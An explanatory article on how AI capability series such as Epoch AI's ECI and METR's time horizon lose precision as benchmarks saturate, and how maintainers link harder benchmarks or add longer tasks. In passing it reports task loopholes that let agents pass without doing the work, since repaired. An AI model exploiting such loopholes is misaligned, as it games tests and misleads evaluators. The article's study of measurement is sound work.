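# Keeping an AI capability series usable: linking new benchmarks into one scale or writing longer agent tasks

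## Two scales for AI ability and why each runs out of room

A capability series is a measure of AI ability that its maintainer reports on a single scale for successive AI models over years. Researchers use such series to judge how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has changed. Two are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one number per model. The time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Both series were introduced in 2025 but also cover older models.

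Both scales exist because a single test stops being useful as models improve. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, can't distinguish two models if it is far too hard or far too easy for both. When the strongest models pass nearly all of it, the benchmark is saturated, and its score no longer shows further progress. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says "years or even months". GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, came out in October 2021, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on it. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, came out in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 87% on it the following August. Anyone who wants a series to last a decade has to add harder material along the way and keep new models comparable with old ones.

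### How a score becomes a place on a scale

Educational testing had this problem first. If one student gets 80% on an easy paper and another gets 55% on a hard one, the percentages alone do not show who is better. Item response theory, the body of statistics that deals with this problem, estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from which questions each person answered correctly, and places both on the same scale. The further a person's ability is above a question's difficulty, the more likely a correct answer; when the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The scale is latent, meaning that statisticians infer ability from patterns in the scores because they cannot observe it directly.

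The calculation uses log-odds rather than percentages. The odds of success are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and an 80% chance gives odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for the 50% chance and about 1.4 for the 80% chance. Each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it changes the percentage a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. A graph of the chance of passing against ability is therefore an S-shaped curve, and a benchmark is saturated when models reach the flat top of the curve.

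### Difficulty from the scores: the ECI

The ECI applies that curve to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The formula subtracts the benchmark's difficulty from the model's ability, multiplies the difference by the benchmark's slope, and uses the exponential function (exp) to convert the result to an expected score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast expected scores rise with ability around that point.

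Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. As ability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score climbs from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark therefore separates models more clearly, but over a shorter range of ability. At abilities of 165 and 175, the same formula gives ARC-AGI scores of 98.4% and 99.8%. A ten-point gap in ability that changed the score by 47 percentage points in the middle of the curve now changes it by 1.4, a difference that ordinary noise in a benchmark run could easily hide.

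In standard item response theory, each item is a single question. Ho and colleagues used average scores on whole benchmarks because question-level results are unavailable for many of them. A benchmark's slope then reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty.

The benchmark difficulties are estimated from the models' scores rather than set by hand. Epoch AI's launch post explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each definition depends on the other, so abilities and difficulties are solved for together, as is ordinary in problems with many unknowns. Ho and colleagues used a single fit to 1,324 scores to estimate 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes.

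An old benchmark and a new one can be linked only through common models, which have scores on both. Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, and GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These two models have no test in common in Epoch AI's table of three mathematics benchmarks, but the index places them about 52 points apart because models in between have scores on more than one benchmark. A link can be weak even when several models have taken both tests. Five models in the table have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, but all five got at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so none was in the informative middle of both curves. The full index has dozens of other benchmarks to help bridge the gap, but the example suggests where error could enter.

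The resulting scale has no natural unit or zero, so someone has to choose both. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, and set its slope to 1, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Either choice works, because absolute values are "meaningless by themselves", as Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts it, and only comparisons between models are informative.

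### Difficulty from a clock: the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a number that people could understand without knowing the tests. They assembled a task suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from choices that take a second to projects that take 30 hours. They rated each task by its human time, that is, how long a skilled person takes to complete it; for most tasks, they timed people doing the work. AI agents, meaning models with tools for working on a computer, then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve that comes to this:

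log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

With time in minutes, log2(human time) counts doublings from one minute, so it is 0 for a one-minute task and 6 for a 64-minute task. The agent's log-odds of success are a on a one-minute task and fall by b each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the log-odds reach zero. At that point b × log2(human time) equals a, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

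Suppose an agent has a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. Its horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on a 32-minute task and 35% on a 128-minute task, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less. These values are made up but realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. In their data, the 50% horizon ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every seven months.

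The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They also don't have an even chance of success on every task at their horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evidently, tasks that take people a similar time can be much harder or easier for an AI.

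### The same curve with a different source of difficulty

The two formulas are close relatives. Replace a with b × log2(horizon), which is the same number, and the second one becomes

log-odds of success = b × (log2(horizon) − log2(human time))

This formula has the same form as the ECI's. The logarithm of the horizon corresponds to ability, the logarithm of human time corresponds to difficulty, and b is the slope. (In the ECI the slope belongs to the benchmark, whereas in METR's original method it belongs to the agent.) The main difference is how they determine difficulty. The ECI infers it from the scores of AI models, while METR sets it from measured human time before any agent has tried the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this approach "capability anchoring" and cite an older example, the Lexile Framework for reading, which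 also ties a unitless ability to an outside quantity.

The ECI can therefore include any benchmark with scores between 0 and 1, whatever its subject, provided that enough models have scores on both it and other benchmarks. Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style rankings, which rate models by wins and losses against each other, because they have no such score. The time horizon can include only tasks with a known or estimated human completion time. Kwa and colleagues could apply their method to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs, because it came with time estimates, but most benchmarks don't. However, a time horizon of two hours is meaningful to someone who has never seen the tasks, unlike an ECI score of 142.

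Measuring tasks by human time also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which the ECI does not assume. This held well on average in METR's first suite, where a straight line in the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why new, longer tasks should follow the same line.

The two series agree fairly well on the models they both cover. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

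### Where the room runs out, and the two repairs

Neither formula has a maximum, but each scale is limited by the difficulty of the benchmarks or tasks behind it. If a model scores 98% on every benchmark in the index, almost nothing in the data separates it from a much stronger one. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% time horizon falls at lengths where there are few or no tasks, so the estimate is mostly extrapolation and can be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

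One repair is to link new, harder benchmarks into a stitched index, which is a series like the ECI that places many benchmarks and models on one latent scale. The maintainer finds a benchmark that the strongest models still largely fail, collects scores on it from models already on the scale, and refits the whole scale. The scores from these shared models determine the new benchmark's difficulty and slope, and the benchmark can then help place models that are too strong for the old tests. Any error in the benchmark's position is called linking error, and it carries over into the ability estimate of every model measured by that benchmark.

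The other repair is to write new tasks that take people longer than most of those in the suite. The maintainer measures or estimates their human times and runs the agents on them. In principle this needs no common models, since a task's human time already fixes its place on the scale. METR's first suite, TH1, dates from March 2025. For TH1.1, in January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But in its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". The newest suite, TH2, is part of the update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks with far longer estimated human times, along with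 more open-ended ones.

A maintainer choosing between these repairs has to weigh cost, the error in joining new material to old, and how far the result depends on what is added. Linking seems cheaper, since an index can reuse other people's scores, while METR has to find out how long people need for long tasks. It is less clear which repair has the smaller joining error. Linking is unreliable if the old and new benchmarks share too few models or the shared models are badly placed, while adding longer tasks causes problems if the time people need stops tracking difficulty for AI. The result depends too much on what is added if a second maintainer, making other reasonable choices, would have published a different trend. Both series are open to this problem. Epoch AI warns that new data can shift a model's value even when its own scores have not changed, and when METR re-estimated 14 models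 for TH1.1, using new infrastructure as well as new tasks, all the horizons moved somewhat.

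## Checking whether a series still separates the newest models

Before choosing a repair, a maintainer needs to check how well the current tests still separate the best models. A decline is easy to miss because the fitting program still produces an estimate for every new model. The maintainer can detect it by watching the error around each estimate, which grows quickly as scores approach 0 or 100%.

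### How precisely one score fixes an ability

Suppose a maintainer has one model's score on one benchmark and works backwards to the model's ability. The answer is uncertain because scores are noisy. In Epoch AI's statistical model, scores vary around the expected score, p, with a standard deviation of

2s × √(p(1 − p))

where s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI estimates s for each benchmark from the data, starting from a typical value of about 0.1, or ten percentage points.

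The noise shrinks near 0 and 100%, which sounds like good news, but the curve flattens there too, and it flattens faster. One extra point of ability raises the expected score by about slope × p(1 − p). Dividing the noise by that amount gives the error in ability:

error ≈ 2s / (slope × √(p(1 − p)))

As p approaches 0 or 1, the square root approaches zero and the error grows without limit.

WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), the two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4, make a good example. If s is 0.1 for both, the formula gives these errors (one standard deviation either way):

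| Model's ability | WeirdML: expected score | WeirdML: error | ARC-AGI: expected score | ARC-AGI: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | ±5.0 | 50% | ±1.9 |
| 155 | 68% | ±5.4 | 88% | ±3.0 |
| 163 | 80% | ±6.3 | 98% | ±6.2 |
| 174 | 91% | ±8.6 | 99.8% | ±19.2 |

For a model at 145.4, ARC-AGI is more than twice as precise as WeirdML. At 163, roughly where the best models stood in the summer of 2026, the two are about equally precise. At 174, ARC-AGI is nearly useless, while WeirdML still gives a rough estimate. So a steep benchmark measures very well at first, but it stops separating models sooner as they improve.

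All of these errors are first-order approximations, which replace the curve with a straight line that touches it at the expected score. They are accurate in the middle of the curve and poor at the ends. The model at 174 has an expected ARC-AGI score of 99.75%, with noise of about one percentage point. A score one point lower than expected would suggest an ability of 166, not the 155 that "±19" implies, and a score one point higher is impossible because it would exceed 100%. A near-perfect score is therefore decent evidence that a model's ability is above some minimum, but almost no evidence of how far above.

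Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't help much. If their errors are independent, combining n benchmarks divides the error by √n, so a maintainer would need about 100 benchmarks like ARC-AGI to place a model at 174 as precisely as one of them places a model at 145.4. A single benchmark that was equally steep but had a difficulty of 174 would give the same precision, once the maintainer knew its position on the scale.

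Real scores show the same flattening. In Epoch AI's table of mathematics results, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini all score 90% or 91% on GSM8K, although they span six points of ability on the full index. Scores also flatten near zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 are nearly seven points apart on the index, but both score 0% on FrontierMath when rounded to the nearest percentage point.

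A quick check is to count the benchmarks on which the newest model scores between 10% and 90%. Statisticians measure the information in a score as one divided by the squared error. By that measure, a benchmark keeps 36% of its maximum information at a score of 90%, but only 4% at 99%. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%. This keeps out wild estimates, but it would also exclude a strong model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks.

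The count also depends on how people run the tests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, 100% on ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC-AGI. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-3 result depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark, measured 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. At 62.7% a benchmark has 94% of its maximum information, and at 99.9% it has less than half a percent. A maintainer who uses the standard harness keeps a usable benchmark, though it may partly measure how well a model works with that harness.

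### How METR's intervals widened

The same reasoning applies to a task suite, where each result is a pass or a fail. A task is most informative about an agent's horizon when the agent has an even chance of passing it, and nearly uninformative when the result is a foregone conclusion. If the slope b is known, the error in the horizon, counted in doublings, is roughly

error ≈ 1 / (b × √(sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks))

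With the made-up slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, results from five tasks that an agent has an even chance of passing determine its horizon only to within a factor of about 2.8 either way. With 31 such tasks, the factor would be about 1.5. The calculation counts each task once because agents often pass or fail a given task every time, so repeated attempts add less information than the same number of new tasks would.

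METR calculates its 95% intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its own results, by task family, task and attempt, and refits the curve to each one. Some samples happen to include very few of the long tasks that a strong agent failed. The curve fitted to those samples doesn't fall to 50% until tasks are extremely long, so the upper ends of the intervals grow first.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first clear case. On TH1, METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. To tighten that bound, METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in TH1.1. On the new suite, the model's estimated horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper bound fell to about 12 hours, or 2.3 times the estimate.

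The improvement didn't last. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, a week after METR published TH1.1. Later that month, METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this was partly due to a mistake in the fitting. The program had included a penalty on steep curves, a form of regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For an agent that passes most of the suite, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the penalty raised the horizon, while for weak agents it tended to lower it. METR removed the penalty on 3 March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

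The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, so the new suite measured Opus 4.6 less precisely than the old suite had measured Opus 4.5.

The result for Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on a few tasks. When METR excluded the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that supplies just five tasks to the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. Even so, a 40% change from so few tasks makes the estimate less trustworthy. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by up to a factor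 of about 1.5, which was also more than for most other models.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, gives the model's estimate as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It adds that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

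This interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that shouldn't be reassuring, because bootstrapping measures only how much the estimate would vary with a different draw from tasks like those in the suite. The interval doesn't account for how the agent would do on kinds of long task that the suite lacks. A maintainer also needs to check how many tasks are near the estimated horizon, and here there were very few. METR didn't publish its next suite, TH2, until November.

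### False ceilings from faulty items

Scores can also level off below 100% for reasons unrelated to ability. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of a benchmark's questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. A maintainer who sees several strong models at 97% may wrongly think the benchmark still has a little room to measure improvement.

The fault also distorts the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of ARC-AGI's puzzles were impossible to pass. The model at 174 would then have an expected score of 96.8% instead of 99.8%, which the standard formula would convert to an ability of about 162. Even a far stronger model would get no higher than that. With the same fault rate, the limit on WeirdML would be about 189, because its curve is shallower and reaches 97% at a higher ability. In the full index, scores on other benchmarks would offset some of this error, and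 the fit might absorb some by making the faulty benchmark's slope shallower. But Epoch AI's formula has no term for a ceiling below 100%, so a shortfall caused by bad questions shows up as noise or as a lack of ability.

In METR's series, the direction of the error depends on whether the faulty tasks are long or short. A long task that nobody can pass looks like a very hard task and lowers the horizons. Unexpected failures on short tasks raise them, for a less obvious reason. METR's curve predicts that a strong agent will almost certainly pass a one-minute task, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Failures on such tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, and for strong agents a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

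METR tested how much occasional failures on easy tasks matter by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. An occasional failure on an easy task, whether due to the agent's mistake or a broken task, can therefore raise a strong agent's 50% horizon, the headline measure of capability.

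One remedy is to cap the predicted chance of success below 100%. METR tried this by multiplying every prediction by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carries some risk of failure. It based that figure loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The capped curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit about as well as the standard curve did. The data therefore give little reason to prefer either, although the choice affects the horizon.

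False ceilings are also one reason METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. If 2% of short tasks were broken, no agent could pass 99% of them, so no agent would be 99% reliable at any task length.

A score alone can't show whether a plateau comes from hard questions or faulty ones. Somebody has to read the items that every strong model fails, which is slow, but few of them remain by that stage. After checking tasks for TH1.1, METR repaired or dropped those with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. Loopholes raise scores, so they can make a suite look more saturated than it is.

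### Is the ECI "saturation-proof"?

Epoch AI launched the ECI as a "saturation-proof" index, which is right in that the scale has no maximum and the saturation of any one benchmark does little harm while harder ones remain. But the precision at the top comes entirely from benchmarks that the best models still partly fail. Epoch AI's statistical model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so perfect scores are entered as 99.9%. That choice would partly determine where a model with full marks on everything landed, though in practice the four-score rule would keep such a model out of the index.

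"Extendable" is a fairer description of the ECI than "saturation-proof", because the index depends on a steady supply of hard benchmarks, which nobody can guarantee. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that new ones become more expensive to create as models improve.

So far the supply has held up well enough for the index to work, though the best models have wider intervals than those of late 2025. These are Epoch AI's figures from the data of 1 September 2026:

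| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is nearly three times as wide as the one for GPT-5.1. Saturation probably explains some of this, but perhaps not all. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchor the scale, so they have no error by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. This is partly why a model close to 150 gets a narrow interval.

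The uncertainty ranges of the last three models in the table overlap almost completely, so their order means little. Two models with overlapping ranges can still be distinguishable, because some of the error is shared and would move both scores together. But Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are only 0.9 points apart, and only a very precise index could distinguish them. The index clearly separates Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5, which came out ten months earlier.

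How much an error of a few points matters depends on how fast the frontier (the best score to date) is rising. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. The rate among non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the full width of Claude Fable 5's interval equals about five and a half months of progress, which is tolerable for a series meant to run for years but much too coarse for ranking models released in the same season.

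More recent scores are close to the line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. When EconoTimes reported on GPT-6 Astra on 28 October 2026, Epoch AI's line stood at about 167, with a 90% range of 164 to 173 for the next record-setting model. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the index changes with each refit. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol stood at 161.1 in the September data.

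A single company can progress at a different pace from the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. The frontier could still have risen at a steady rate, because Anthropic started that second period about three points behind GPT-5 and finished it in the lead.

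False ceilings could also make progress at the frontier look slower than it is. If some of the hardest benchmarks contain faulty questions, even a perfect model may not score 100% on them, and the index will tend to place the newest models too low. Epoch AI's intervals don't reflect this error, because they are calculated on the assumption that a perfect model can score 100%.

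## Linking a new benchmark into an existing scale

To link a new benchmark, a maintainer has to choose it, score common models on it, fit the statistical model, fix the scale's zero and unit, and publish the revised values. The central calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### A link worked by hand

Suppose an index already places three models at 150, 160 and 170, and the maintainer runs all three on a new benchmark:

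| Common model's ability | Score on the new benchmark | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 18.2% | −1.5 |
| 160 | 37.8% | −0.5 |
| 170 | 62.2% | +0.5 |

In the ECI's formula, the log-odds of the expected score equal slope × (ability − difficulty). The three points should therefore lie on a straight line, and they do. The log-odds rise by 1 for every 10 points of ability, so the slope is 0.1. They reach zero halfway between 160 and 170, so the difficulty is 165.

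A new model then scores 80% on the benchmark. The log-odds of 80% are about 1.39, and dividing by the slope puts the model 13.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at about 179. The older, nearly saturated benchmarks might have shown only that the model was above 170.

Two common models would have been enough to draw the line, because it has only two unknowns. The third tests whether a straight line fits. Real scores never fit this neatly, and one distorted score among the three would move the line and the new model's estimate. The new model is also nine points above the strongest common model, so its estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the range the common models cover.

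### Picking the benchmark

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and considers whether it can maintain them. Wide use especially helps with linking, because a benchmark that many developers already report has scores for models that are already on the scale.

The slope largely determines how long a benchmark will remain useful. By Epoch AI's figures, a model's ability must rise by about 13 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but by about 35 points on WeirdML. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will cross that range in about 11 months on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on one like WeirdML. A maintainer can't know the slope before testing any models, but a few trial runs give a rough idea. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* combines slope, difficulty and noise into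 a curve of how precisely a benchmark measures ability at each level, which makes it convenient to compare candidates.

A benchmark aimed at the middle of the current range can soon become too easy for the best models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used questions chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public board had scored above that band, and the best had reached 91.6%. The paper estimates that the band held for about six weeks. The test still separates the full range of models very well, with scores spread over 91 percentage points. But someone extending an index upwards should choose a benchmark on which the best current model scores much lower than 75%.

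Scores on a new benchmark can also be too low to link it well. Ho and colleagues thought their fit had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models did well on them and most scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an individual question only if at least one model in a reference panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. For a whole benchmark, a maintainer should probably look for several models in that range, since one model can't determine a slope.

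The ECI has added benchmarks fairly slowly compared with the number available. Ho and colleagues used 38, the index launched with 39, and Epoch AI's overview page gives 41. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for 8 July reported that Epoch AI had begun tracking nine more benchmarks in June and another 13 since then, in areas such as agentic work, cybersecurity and research-level physics. Only seven of the latest additions fed into the index.

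The scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only their best results, so a link based entirely on their reports could be biased. To limit this bias, Epoch AI relies on its own runs and the leaderboards, where unfavorable results are published too. It has also added older, easier benchmarks, using scores from developers' reports, because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise.

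### Picking the common models

FrontierMath shows why common models should be spread out in ability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ability of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an ability of 142.0 and scored 19%. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.32 and gives a difficulty of about 147. It predicts that GPT-5, with an ability of 150, would score about 75%, but GPT-5 scored 25%.

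If the maintainer uses GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 instead, the slope falls to 0.12 and the difficulty rises to about 159. The two smaller models are only three points apart, so ordinary noise in either score changes the line greatly. Even the wider pair is a poor basis for a link, because both scores are well below 50% and the difficulty is nine points above the stronger model.

Unlike school examiners, maintainers of AI indices can give every test to the same test-takers. *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients*, which linked three sets of questions about symptoms, describes this as the strongest design for linking. It is rarely practical with people when the tests are long. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answered every question in a benchmark, so the researchers could fit parts of the benchmark separately and use the models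 to join them. An index maintainer can likewise run old models on a new benchmark, as long as those models remain available.

It is less clear how many common models are enough. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions using question difficulties and model abilities from six well-known benchmarks. It found that the estimation methods that scale to large benchmarks can produce unreliable rankings and question-level results if there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. The classical methods could become too slow to use.

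These simulations concerned individual questions. The ECI estimates only two main numbers for a whole benchmark, plus its noise, so it should need fewer models. But the warning about the distribution of abilities still applies. A dozen frontier models released in the same season may have nearly the same ability. If so, they determine the slope little better than a couple of models would.

### Refitting everything or holding old values fixed

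The worked example treated the three common models' abilities as exact and solved only for the new benchmark's difficulty and slope. With this method, a maintainer never has to revise an old value. A related method, fixed-parameter calibration, holds the old tests' difficulties and slopes fixed and uses them to place both the models and the new test on the scale.

The ECI instead uses joint refitting, which psychometricians call concurrent calibration. All the scores, old and new, go into one table, with gaps where a model has not taken a test, and the program re-estimates every value. The gaps are not a serious problem in themselves. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting*, which links ten health questionnaires, cites simulations in which joint fits were accurate even when the tests had few questions in common.

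Joint refitting makes fuller use of the data. If the model at 170 does surprisingly well on the new benchmark, a joint fit can raise its score slightly, whereas a fit with abilities held fixed can adjust only the benchmark's difficulty and slope. But joint refitting keeps changing past scores, which is awkward for anyone who has already cited them. Holding old values fixed avoids this. As *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* explains, a reference scale established this way stays the same for as long as the measurements continue.

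Unfortunately, errors in the old values stay too. Suppose all three common models in the worked example were listed three points too low. The maintainer would put the new benchmark's difficulty at 162 instead of 165, and every later model measured only by that benchmark would also come out three points too low. Better evidence about the three models would not correct this until somebody revised the old values.

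Educational researchers have tested this weakness. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) cites a comparison of several ways to add questions to a computerised test, in which treating the test-takers' abilities as exact produced the highest error. The Swedish researchers used that method anyway because their way of assigning questions to people depended on it. They note that the problem is worse when the original test is short, because the abilities are then less certain. In an AI index, the equivalent of a short test is a common model with few informative scores.

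When the data are good, the choice between joint fitting and separate fits linked afterwards may hardly matter. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* compared the two methods on six pairs of exam forms taken by the same people. The average difference in question difficulty between the methods ranged from 0.009 to 0.094 units of log-odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the largest of those differences would equal about one ECI point.

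Joint fitting is harder to justify when the scale covers a very wide range. *Developmental Change in Associations Between Mental Health and Academic Ability Across Grades* had to link vocabulary tests from grades 1 to 12, and rejected a joint fit because it assumes that one statistical model describes first-graders and twelfth-graders equally well. The ECI makes a similarly strong assumption when it puts Llama 2-7B and the latest reasoning models on one scale.

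Joint fits can also fail. In *Modeling Response Time and Responses in Multidimensional Health Measurement*, the researchers preferred joint fitting in principle, but two of their models did not converge on four sparse batches. They fitted three batches together and attached the fourth with fixed-parameter calibration.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues applied fixed-parameter calibration to language-model benchmarks. They used 395 models on six tests, including GSM8K and WinoGrande, and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. They started with one test and added the others one at a time in random order. They fitted each new test while holding fixed the parameters of the questions selected from earlier tests, then used a sample of the new test's questions to predict models' full scores.

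With 100 questions per test, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as the suite grew. On the six-test suite, the predicted and true rankings had a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement) with both fixed-parameter calibration and joint refitting. With 25 questions per test, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.89, respectively. Results on the six-test suite were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU.

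This result is encouraging for keeping a stable history, but it doesn't fully test what a capability series needs. Habba and colleagues added tests in random order, so they did not study what happens when each new test is harder than the last and the newest models are stronger than all the earlier ones. Errors could build up in that case even if they don't when the order is random. The researchers also judged the method by how well it predicted scores, while a series has to get the distances between models right.

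*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle way, in which Duolingo can update its English test without refitting its whole history. The method fits each three-month period separately, uses questions shared between periods to put the fits on one scale, and then averages the estimates for each question, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each fit also starts from assumptions about what questions are typically like. A simple average would count these assumptions once per period and make the estimates look too certain, so the method removes the duplicates.

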